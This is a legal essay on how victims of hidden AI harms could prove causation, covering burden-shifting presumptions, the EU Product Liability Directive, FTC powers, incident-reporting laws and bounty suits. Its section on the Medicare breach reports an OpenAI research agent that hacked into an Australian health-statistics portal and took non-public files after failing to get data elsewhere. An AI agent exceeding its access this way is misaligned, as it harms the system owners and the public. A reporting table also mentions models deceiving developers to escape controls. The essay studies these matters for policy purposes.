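Discovery gives a claimant with a plausible complaint access to the defendant's evidence but leaves her with the whole burden of proof. It can also fail to get her the evidence she needs most. The applicants suing Workday, for example, got neither the company's bias tests nor its customers' data.

A victim can usually get very little information before filing a lawsuit. U.S. federal rules let people take testimony before a suit to keep it from being lost, but generally not to find out whether they have a claim. Texas also lets a judge order a deposition to investigate a possible claim if the likely benefit outweighs the burden. English courts can order an innocent third party to name a wrongdoer. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), a company knew that people were importing a chemical in breach of its patent but not who they were, and the House of Lords ordered the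 customs authorities to identify them. A patient who received dangerous advice from a hospital website might use such an order to learn whose model wrote it, but only if she already knew the advice was dangerous.

### Records that no longer exist

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith would not produce the jewel, so the judge told the jury to assume that the stones had been of the finest quality.

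Since 2015, federal courts have applied a stricter test to lost electronic records. Before telling jurors to assume that the lost data would have hurt the defendant's case, a judge must find that the data cannot be replaced and that the defendant should have kept it for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of it. If the defendant was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage to the claimant's case, for example by letting her tell the jury about the missing data.

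Some state courts go further and shift the burden of proof to a defendant who failed to keep evidence the plaintiff needs. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence*, an article for claimants' lawyers, discusses *Galanek*, a California case in which a lawyer had failed to preserve the car his client needed as evidence in another lawsuit. Because she could no longer prove that his mistake had hurt her, the court made him prove that it had not. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital must prove it was not negligent if it failed to keep legally required surgical records and the patient cannot make her case without them.

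For hidden harm, it matters whether the duty to keep records depends on the prospect of a lawsuit. In federal court, the duty normally begins when a company should expect to be sued. If the deployer of the health assistant deletes every conversation after 30 days and no patient complains for nine years, it has broken no such duty, and the court has no grounds for an inference against it. Florida's approach would work better because the hospital must keep surgical records whether or not anyone is likely to sue. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty for high-risk systems, but the minimum period for keeping their automatic logs is only six months.

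### Warnings that nobody gave

When a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person has to prove that she would have followed a warning. *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina* notes that this makes causation substantially harder to prove than in other product cases. She can only guess what she would have done after reading a label that did not exist, and she has a reason to guess in her own favor.

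Under the heeding presumption, courts assume that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that she never read the manual. JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey*, which includes cases up to 2018, counted 16 states that recognized the presumption, some only in limited circumstances. In New Jersey, it applies mainly when the claimant cannot offer direct evidence of how she would have reacted to a warning.

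In *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Inc* (2009), the Nevada Supreme Court treated the presumption as shifting the burden of proving causation to the manufacturer. According to JD Supra, the court rejected the presumption partly because it did not want to encourage companies to rely on warnings. New York's position is less clear. The state's highest court left the question open in an asbestos case, according to a trial court decision published by the New York Courts, because nobody had properly raised it and the claimant had offered evidence that he would have followed a warning.

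The presumption could help a chatbot user who never learned that the operator was paying for the chatbot's recommendations. But the operator might have good evidence against it. In the book experiment described earlier, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label, which suggests that most of those who chose one without a warning would have done so with one.

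### The double dose

In the Second Circuit case *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), government doctors had mistakenly prescribed a patient 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. She took that amount for a month and the maximum dose for a little over two months. About four months after stopping, she learned she had primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal disease of the arteries in the lungs. She died while the case was pending.

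Her husband had to prove that Danocrine caused the disease and also that the overdose did, since she might have fallen ill on the permitted dose too. No study existed because so few people had ever taken that much. A lung specialist testified that her symptoms had begun soon after the overdose and followed the same course as other drug-induced cases. He had also ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease. The appeals court accepted this as enough to show that Danocrine caused the disease.

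For the second step, Judge Guido Calabresi relied on a more general rule. If an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a judge or jury may find that the carelessness caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence that it did not. Calabresi's example came from *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a vehicle without lights was in a collision at night. The driver could answer that a full moon or bright street lamps had made the vehicle easy to see.

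The rule can change the result. If the risk of the disease rises in proportion to the dose, a double dose doubles the risk, and the attributable fraction is exactly 50%. A claimant who must show more than 50% would lose if there were no other evidence. In this case the specialist had also testified that the overdose itself was to blame, so the husband did not depend entirely on the rule.

Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls *Zuchowicz* the most provocative case of its kind and warns that courts often have only intuition to judge whether such classifications are sound. Overdoses often increase the risk of side effects, but nobody had shown that a double dose of this drug increased the risk of this disease. The same problem will arise with AI. Skipping safety tests almost certainly makes harmful advice more likely, but knowing this helps little in determining whether a particular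 test would have prevented a particular answer.

Calabresi set out some limits in *Gustafson v. Target* (2016). A 76-year-old shopper had broken her hip in a store restroom, and experts thought the door might have closed too fast. Applying New York law, the court considered how much the defect raised the risk, which side was better placed to explain the accident, and whether that law favored liability in that setting. The shopper lost. She had given conflicting accounts of her fall, and her lawyers had chosen not to record her testimony in the two years before she died.

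Under that approach, an AI user gets more help with questions the developer is better placed to answer, such as why its model gave the advice and whether more testing would have changed it. She gets less help with whether she followed the advice, because she is better placed to know. If she cannot remember a conversation from nine years ago, a court might treat her as it treated the shopper, or more leniently, since she did not choose to lose the evidence.

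### The missing lifeguard

In June 1961, Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. Nobody saw it happen. State law required a lifeguard or a sign saying there was none, and the motel had provided neither. A jury nevertheless found for the motel.

The motel in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) was required to provide a lifeguard at its pool or post a sign saying there was none, and it did neither. The Supreme Court of California unanimously ordered a new trial at which the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the Hafts' deaths. The motel argued that a sign would have made no difference because the Hafts could see that no lifeguard was there. The court replied that an owner who ignores both options cannot limit its liability to the cheaper one.

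The family had shown that the motel broke the law and that a competent lifeguard would very probably have saved the two swimmers. They could not show more, largely because the breach had also deprived them of a witness, the lifeguard. The court thought this made the motel more responsible for the missing evidence than the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*, whose carelessness had not caused the uncertainty. The motel might still have escaped liability with, for example, medical evidence that a swimmer had died before anyone could have reached him.

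An AI developer could be in a similar position if a law required it to monitor conversations for signs of danger. Monitoring would protect users and create a record. If the developer failed to monitor and a user came to harm, the breach would have deprived the user of both the protection and the evidence.

California has not applied the rule to every serious breach. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a delivery worker sued the owners of a 300-unit apartment complex where three men had beaten her and tried to rape her. In the previous year, the owners had received 45 reports of broken fences and gates, and police had come about 50 times. Police had advised the owners to have guards during the day, but they usually had them only at night. The attackers were never caught, so the worker could not show that they were outsiders whom a locked gate would have stopped. The Supreme Court of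 California ended her case before trial by four votes to three. It refused to shift the burden and said that even a flagrant lack of security would not have justified doing so.

The dissenters thought a jury could reasonably find that guards would have deterred most attackers. The case differs from *Haft* partly because lifeguards usually save a person drowning in front of them, while a security guard may be on the other side of a complex with 28 buildings. A skipped safety test could resemble either case, depending on how reliably the test would find the flaw.

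### Would more care have prevented the harm?

Gabriel Weil argues that negligence claims against AI developers face a serious obstacle. As Ramakrishnan recounts the argument, a claimant who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have prevented her injury. The developer might have missed the flaw, or found it and released the model anyway. Because AI models are so opaque, Weil thinks claimants will struggle to prove that the test would have made a difference, and he prefers strict liability, which does not require that proof.

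Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this kind of proof when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. Besides the heeding presumption and the rulings in *Zuchowicz* and *Haft*, he cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). The appeals court in that case awarded full damages because a ship's captain did not turn back for a crew member last seen more than five hours earlier, although nobody could show that a search would have found him. Ramakrishnan adds that jurors usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of causation. He doubts that strict liability would help as much as Weil expects, because judges who no longer heard evidence of fault might become stricter about causation.

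He also rejects Weil's view that a developer cannot be held liable in negligence for releasing a model whose dangers nobody knows how to remove. Courts have held drug companies liable for selling a drug that was too harmful for anyone to use. If a jury finds that a developer should not have released its model at all, causation is easy to prove, because without the release the model would not have advised the patient.

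When the defendant carelessly skipped a test, the model's opacity may matter less than Weil suggests. Anyone who still has the model can run the test now and see whether it finds the flaw. If it usually does, the claimant has proved half of the causal link between the carelessness and the harm without explaining how the model works.

The patient must also show what the developer would have done with the result. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the best tool helped an AI agent find a hidden flaw in 58% of attempts. If the skipped audit would have done as well, the patient would need to show at least an 86% chance that the developer would have fixed or withheld the model, because 86% of 58% is about 50%. If the audit would only have chatted with the model and succeeded 35.5% of the time, she would lose even if the developer was certain to act on a finding. Weil is right that the ordinary standard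 can defeat such a claim, but a court that followed *Zuchowicz* could let a jury decide it.

Ramakrishnan's reply is strongest when fault is obvious and the harm is clearly connected to the model. In most cases of hidden harm, neither is true. In *Zuchowicz*, the court connected the overdose to the disease only after a specialist had testified that the drug caused it. The health-assistant patients cannot establish that earlier link, because there is only a 20% chance that the flaw had anything to do with their hospital stay.

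### The European presumptions

The European Union has put presumptions into legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and defines software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A May 2026 correction set that date because the original text said "after December 9", which left products launched on December 9 covered by neither the old directive nor the new one.

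Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, though judges must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This is a bigger change in much of continental Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts have no equivalent of American discovery. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge has to protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would have helped the British Uber drivers who received 40 or more disorganized tables.

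Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but it adds several presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose the evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
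| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these. It can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defense for some products. A developer cannot use this defense merely because it never looked for the defect. It also usually cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect appeared after launch if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, under the developer's control.

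The last presumption in the table seems designed for AI, but how much it helps claimants depends largely on what "likely" means. If it means more than 50%, the presumption gives little help in a country that already uses that standard. It would help more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact. If "likely" can mean a lower probability, the health-assistant patients could argue that a 20% chance is enough, but it would be odd to call a causal link likely when it is probably absent.

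They might do better with the presumption for typical damage. A patient who overdosed after the assistant gave her the wrong dose has suffered the damage typical of such a defect. If the assistant was instead slightly slow to send a patient to a doctor, her hospital stay is typical of the defect but also of being ill. Even if the court presumed causation, the developer could try to rebut it with the same study, which shows an 80% chance that she would have been hospitalized anyway.

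The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It covers resulting financial losses, such as hospital bills, but not purely financial ones, so it would not help the shopper who overpaid for eggs. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

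The time limits are more generous than in most American states. A claimant has three years from the day she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. For the patient who learned of the flaw nine years after her hospital stay, the three-year limit would end in March 2039, but the ten-year limit would require her to sue by January 2037 unless a court extended the 25-year exception to cover an injury whose cause was hidden. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, which may matter for models that developers frequently retrain.

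### The directive that Europe dropped

The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to accompany the Product Liability Directive. In a draft of the product rules, the Council of the European Union described the AI proposal as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. The proposal would therefore have applied to deployers as well as manufacturers, and could have covered discrimination or financial loss where national law allows people to sue over them.

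The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let a person seek evidence about a high-risk AI system before suing, if the company had refused her request and she could show that a claim was plausible. If the company then disobeyed a court order to disclose the evidence, the court would have presumed that it had been careless. Courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, which is the link that Weil worries about. The claimant would still have had to show the fault, a reasonable likelihood that it had influenced the output, and that the output had caused her damage.

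The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Opponents had argued that the new product rules and the EU AI Act were enough. That may be true for someone with a physical injury, but a rejected job applicant or someone with a purely financial loss depends on whatever national law offers.

### Telling people about automated decisions

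Presumptions are more useful to people who know software has affected them. American credit law has required some notices for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must generally tell the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain that she can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that rejects someone because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An employer must give an applicant the report before rejecting her.

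These notices help people find errors in their own files, but they are worse at exposing a flaw in the model because each applicant learns only about herself. A lender can truthfully tell a thousand women that their credit histories were too short without revealing that it accepted men with equally short ones. One federal rule does involve a comparison, requiring a lender to tell a customer when it has used her credit report to give her materially worse terms than many of its other customers get, although the lender can avoid this by sending all applicants their credit scores.

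European data protection law applies more broadly. It limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and it gives people a right to meaningful information about how such decisions work. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

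The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits to tell people when they use the systems to make or help make decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously harms them. Both rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to notify people, until December 2027 at the latest. In California, businesses that already use automated technology for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care must meet new notice and access rules by January 1, 2027.

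Nearly all of these rights depend on a decision about a particular person. A user who asks a chatbot for medical advice or a book recommendation decides for herself what to do, so the company may obey every notice rule without ever telling her that the advice was bad.

### The reward for not looking

The main objection to relying on liability is that it can discourage companies from looking for harm. The legal scholars Wendy Wagner and Margaret Berger each argued in 1997 that ordinary causation rules give makers of toxic products a reason not to test them, because claimants may be unable to prove their case without test results.

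Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI, because regulators require testing in other industries with dangerous products, while society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. His example is a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs can show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims will often be unable to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to publish, which is the riskier option. Under negligence, it also has a reason not to, because a jury may find the release itself careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability doesn't provide this deterrent.

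A company also has reasons to test. It can use the results to show that it took care, as OpenAI did when it told the court in the Raine case that GPT-4o had passed thorough safety testing. Customers may demand evidence of safety. But both give the company more reason to run tests that its model will probably pass than to look for harm nobody has noticed.

Changing the burden of proof could make it expensive for a defendant not to know whether it caused harm. Suppose the health assistant's flaw has been proved and all 50,000 hospitalized patients sue. How much the developer owes depends on who has to prove causation and what evidence exists.

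| Evidence on causation | Patients must prove it | Developer must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $5 billion |
| A population study showing a 20% chance for each patient | Nothing | Nothing |
| The study and reruns, showing a 71% chance for 14,000 patients and none for the rest | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

When the patients have the burden of proof, the developer does best if nobody learns anything. Shifting the burden to the developer gives it a reason to commission a population study, which would save it $5 billion. But it would then also have a reason to delete the conversations, since rerunning them would bring its bill back up to $1.4 billion. Reversing the burden therefore works best with a duty to keep records and a rule that companies that breach this duty cannot use averages to defend themselves. Keeping medical conversations for ten years also creates a risk,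 because hackers could steal them.

Berger proposed, more radically, to stop requiring proof of general causation and make companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about their products' risks. That would remove the reward for ignorance, but it would also make companies pay people whom their products had not hurt. The *Saelzler* majority refused to shift the burden, partly to avoid that result.

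Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that did not hire independent experts to look for the kind of harm that occurred, or that skipped a precaution used by a comparable developer. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be held personally liable. He doubts any of these measures would fully correct the incentive, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs.

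### People who never sue

A presumption helps only people who make a claim. If one in 1,000 of the 50,000 hospitalized patients suspects the assistant and sues, the developer pays $5 million for $1 billion in harm, even if a court reverses the burden and all 50 claimants win. The European directive also lets groups sue on behalf of injured people, but those groups would first have to discover the problem.

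Telling patients about the flaw could achieve more than changing the burden of proof. Suppose the developer wrote to the 100,000 patients whose advice the flaw had changed, and one in ten of the 14,000 who had been hospitalized decided to sue. There would be a 71% chance that the flaw had hurt any one of them, which is enough under the ordinary standard of proof if the court accepts the reruns. Those 1,400 patients could recover $140 million without any presumption, 28 times as much as the 50 who sued on their own. The developer has little reason to send that letter unless someone can force it to.

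## Enforcement that does not depend on a victim's complaint

A government agency can force a developer to write to patients who received different advice because of a flaw, even if nobody has complained. In the United States, the main agency with this power is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

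That test avoids the main problem in the health-assistant example. The FTC would have to show that the flaw caused about 10,000 extra hospital stays, but not which of the 50,000 hospitalized patients it hurt, so the 20% figure that defeats each patient's own claim would not matter. The patients could not have avoided a flaw they knew nothing about. The injury to each person can even be tiny, because the FTC has long counted a small harm to many people as substantial.

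### Demanding records without a claimant

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents or testimony, and ask a court to enforce it. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about how companion chatbots affect children.

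In October 2026 the agency turned to the safety of AI models more broadly. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News and said the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies.

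The FTC could make these demands without first suing, which a private claimant would have to do. But regulators also need a reason to look, and the demands followed months of public scrutiny of both companies. If a flaw has attracted no attention, an agency may have no more reason to suspect it than a patient does.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches, employees followed or searched innocent customers, and the company discouraged employees from revealing the technology. A customer might notice an employee following her without knowing that software had flagged her. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition and agreed to delete the images and the algorithms it had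 developed from them, though the customers received nothing.

### What money a regulator can recover

For decades the FTC asked federal judges to order refunds under a provision that mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday lenders who had misled borrowers, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision does not authorize refunds. The ruling freed the lenders from an order to pay $1.27 billion.

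The FTC can still obtain refunds from a company that breaks one of its specific consumer protection rules. Otherwise it must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that hid bad test results could meet that standard, but one that never ran the tests probably would not. The agency can also seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, mainly when a company knowingly breaks a rule or violates an earlier order.

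The FTC generally has three years to start a case for refunds, so a study that exposes the flaw nine years later comes too late. A claim for penalties would also be too late under the five-year limit in *Gabelli*. The agency could still order the company to stop any ongoing practice.

Most states have laws against deceptive business practices, and many let the attorney general seek both refunds and penalties. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarized patients' records for at least four hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. He could bring the case without finding a patient whom a bad summary had hurt. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it promised to tell hospitals more about the software's risks and limits.

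### Laws that require companies to report incidents

Regulators would need less luck if companies had to tell them about problems. Recent laws require this for some AI incidents.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
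| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

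The California law would not cover the flawed health assistant. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Ten thousand hospital stays spread over a year do not fit that definition. The European rules are closer to what the patients need because they cover serious harm to one person's health. But the duty to report a high-risk system begins only after the company has found a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm.

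All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that does not look for harm has nothing to report. The reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. The state plans to publish only anonymized summaries, from which a patient will not learn that someone harmed her.

Companies may also report less if they expect to be punished for what they report. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they report an unintentional violation within ten days to a program run by NASA. A similar rule could spare AI developers a fine for flaws they report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue.

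### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a harm can stay hidden without a binding deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program. It took public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

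| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email during a daily check | 84 |
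| September 15 | The agency confirms the security hole | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The harm therefore appears to have been limited, but the prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

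A reporting deadline for OpenAI would have shortened only part of the delay. With a 15-day limit starting on August 12, Services Australia would have received the email by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did, and with a 72-hour limit, almost four weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The agency had not noticed the breach, so it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reviewed its old records.

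Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far did not cover the agent incidents OpenAI had recently disclosed. OpenAI was preparing a voluntary reporting framework, but Johnston wanted legislators to expand the existing laws.

### Testers who pose as customers

People outside government can look for hidden harm by pretending to be customers. Housing groups have done this for decades. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company renting apartments near Richmond, Virginia, told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that none were available and told a white tester that some were.

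Coleman had never intended to rent an apartment, but the Supreme Court let her sue. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person", regardless of race, a right to truthful information about whether housing is available, and the company had violated her right. The white tester had received truthful information, so he could not sue on the same basis. The Court also let the housing group behind the test sue, because the group alleged that the company's practices had damaged its counseling and referral services.

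In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when organizations can sue under *Havens*. Doctors' groups opposed to abortion challenged the rules for the abortion drug mifepristone and argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying and opposing those rules. The Court unanimously rejected that argument, calling *Havens* an unusual case and saying that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". A housing group whose counseling suffers may still be able to sue, but a nonprofit that spends $50,000 testing chatbots cannot treat that expense as its injury.

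Individual testers are in a less certain position because *TransUnion* made it harder to sue over a violated right without further harm. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a woman could sue hotels for omitting information about disabled access from their websites if she had no plans to stay there, but it dismissed the case as moot.

Software is easier to test than landlords because a group could send a hiring tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and detect a bias too small to show up when one person applies twice. The group would still need a law that lets it sue over the result. No federal law gives chatbot users a right to honest recommendations comparable to Coleman's right to honest answers about apartments. The District of Columbia's consumer law does let people sue over products they obtained in order to test them. Elsewhere,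 testers can take their results to a regulator, which does not need standing to open an investigation.

### Private suits on the government's behalf

Someone inside a company may know about a hidden harm long before any tester does. The federal False Claims Act lets such a person sue the company for defrauding the government and receive up to 30% of the proceeds if the suit succeeds. Lawyers call this a qui tam action, or bounty suit. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over.

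Suppose a developer sold the health assistant to a federal health program and hid test results that revealed its flaw. An engineer who knew about the results might have a claim, and the developer could owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The patients' own losses would not count toward the damages, and there would be no claim if only private customers had paid for the assistant.

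Siegel (2023), in *The New Standing Problem and Its Legislative Solution*, wants Congress to use bounty suits more widely to get around *TransUnion*. The United States always has standing to enforce its own laws, and the Supreme Court has held that the government can assign part of its claim to a private person. Congress could therefore create a penalty owed to the government, in place of the $100 to $1,000 that a consumer may now collect under the credit reporting law, and let the consumer sue for it. An early copyright law split penalties equally between the author and the United States. Siegel suggests giving the consumer about 90% of the penalty, since giving the consumer all of it might lead judges to ask how the new claim differs from the one they rejected.

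Siegel would let only the person whose rights a company violated sue, so that the victim receives the money. This would help people who know about the violation but cannot show a concrete loss, though it would do little for those who are unaware of it. Most older bounty laws allowed anyone to sue, which would be better for hidden harm because an engineer or researcher could bring the case. Victims would then receive less or nothing unless the law reserved part of the penalty for them.

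Defendants argue that bounty suits violate the Constitution by giving private people the president's power to enforce the law. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of using false diagnosis codes to collect too much from US Medicare. A federal judge in Florida dismissed her suit in 2024, reasoning that she was acting as a government officer whom the president had not appointed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the same judge has ruled this way twice.

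The Eleventh Circuit revived *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* on September 1, 2026. It held that a whistleblower is not an officer because her role ends with the case and brings no regular pay. Four other appeals courts had already reached the same result. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments about presidential power back to the trial judge, and Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* predicts that the challenges will continue. Siegel notes that three Supreme Court justices expressed doubts about such suits in 2023. He answers that the first Congress passed several bounty laws, which makes it hard to argue that the Constitution forbids such suits.

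The government can also end a bounty suit it dislikes. Brook Jackson worked for a contractor that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The Justice Department at first declined to join her case but later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims were weak, conflicted with public health policy and would be costly to litigate. Willett, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Siegel foresaw that a hostile administration could end consumers' suits this way. He would deny the government that power, or require it to pursue any claim that was not frivolous.

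### Public nuisance

State and local governments can also sue over widespread harm as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to use a public road or breathe clean air. The government does not have to prove which individuals the defendant hurt. The usual remedy is a court order requiring the defendant to end the problem or pay to have it ended.

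Lawsuits over opioid painkillers tested how far this idea extends. In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million toward the cost of the opioid crisis. The state's highest court reversed the order 5–1 in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product. It noted that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills after selling them and had supplied only about 3% of the opioids prescribed in the state. In 2024, Ohio's highest court ruled that a state law on defective products barred a similar claim, ending a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

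Other judges have accepted such claims. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, and the company later settled with the city for about $230 million. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a claim by a city and a county in West Virginia against three drug distributors.

The Oklahoma court's point about control would be weaker against many AI developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time, which Johnson & Johnson could not do with pills in a patient's cabinet. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the drug company. It would be harder to show that the health assistant violated a public right, since a court might see 10,000 hospital stays as 10,000 private injuries. If the claim succeeded, the court could order the developer to end the nuisance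 by paying doctors to recheck the advice patients received, but that order would not cover patients' past hospital bills.

### Politics, resources and excessive penalties

Elected officials influence all of this enforcement. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives seemed to Curi to confirm this. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, so the evidence is mixed. Political control can also lead to too little enforcement. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, and the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate-impact charges. State attorneys general provide some protection against both problems, since they come from both parties and do not answer to the president.

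Agencies are also small; the FTC has fewer than 1,500 employees to oversee most of the economy. An agency that waits for complaints will miss hidden harm, as New York City's enforcement of its bias-audit law showed. Groups like the one that tested Instacart's prices can help find such harm, but the agency needs enough staff to follow up.

Penalties could also be far larger than the harm. California allows up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. Suppose a developer falsely advertised the health assistant as safe and all its users lived in California. If a judge counted one violation per user, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for $1 billion in harm. Counting only the 100,000 patients whose advice the flaw changed would lower it to $250 million. Judges can impose less than the maximum, but the developer might also face the FTC, other states and private lawsuits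 over the same flaw. Courts could reduce this risk by subtracting what the developer had already paid.

### Getting money to people nobody can identify

Civil penalties usually go to the government. They can deter a company as well as damages can, but the people it hurt get nothing unless the law directs the money to them. For example, Siegel points out that the Labor Department can sue an employer for unpaid minimum wages and pass the money on to the workers.

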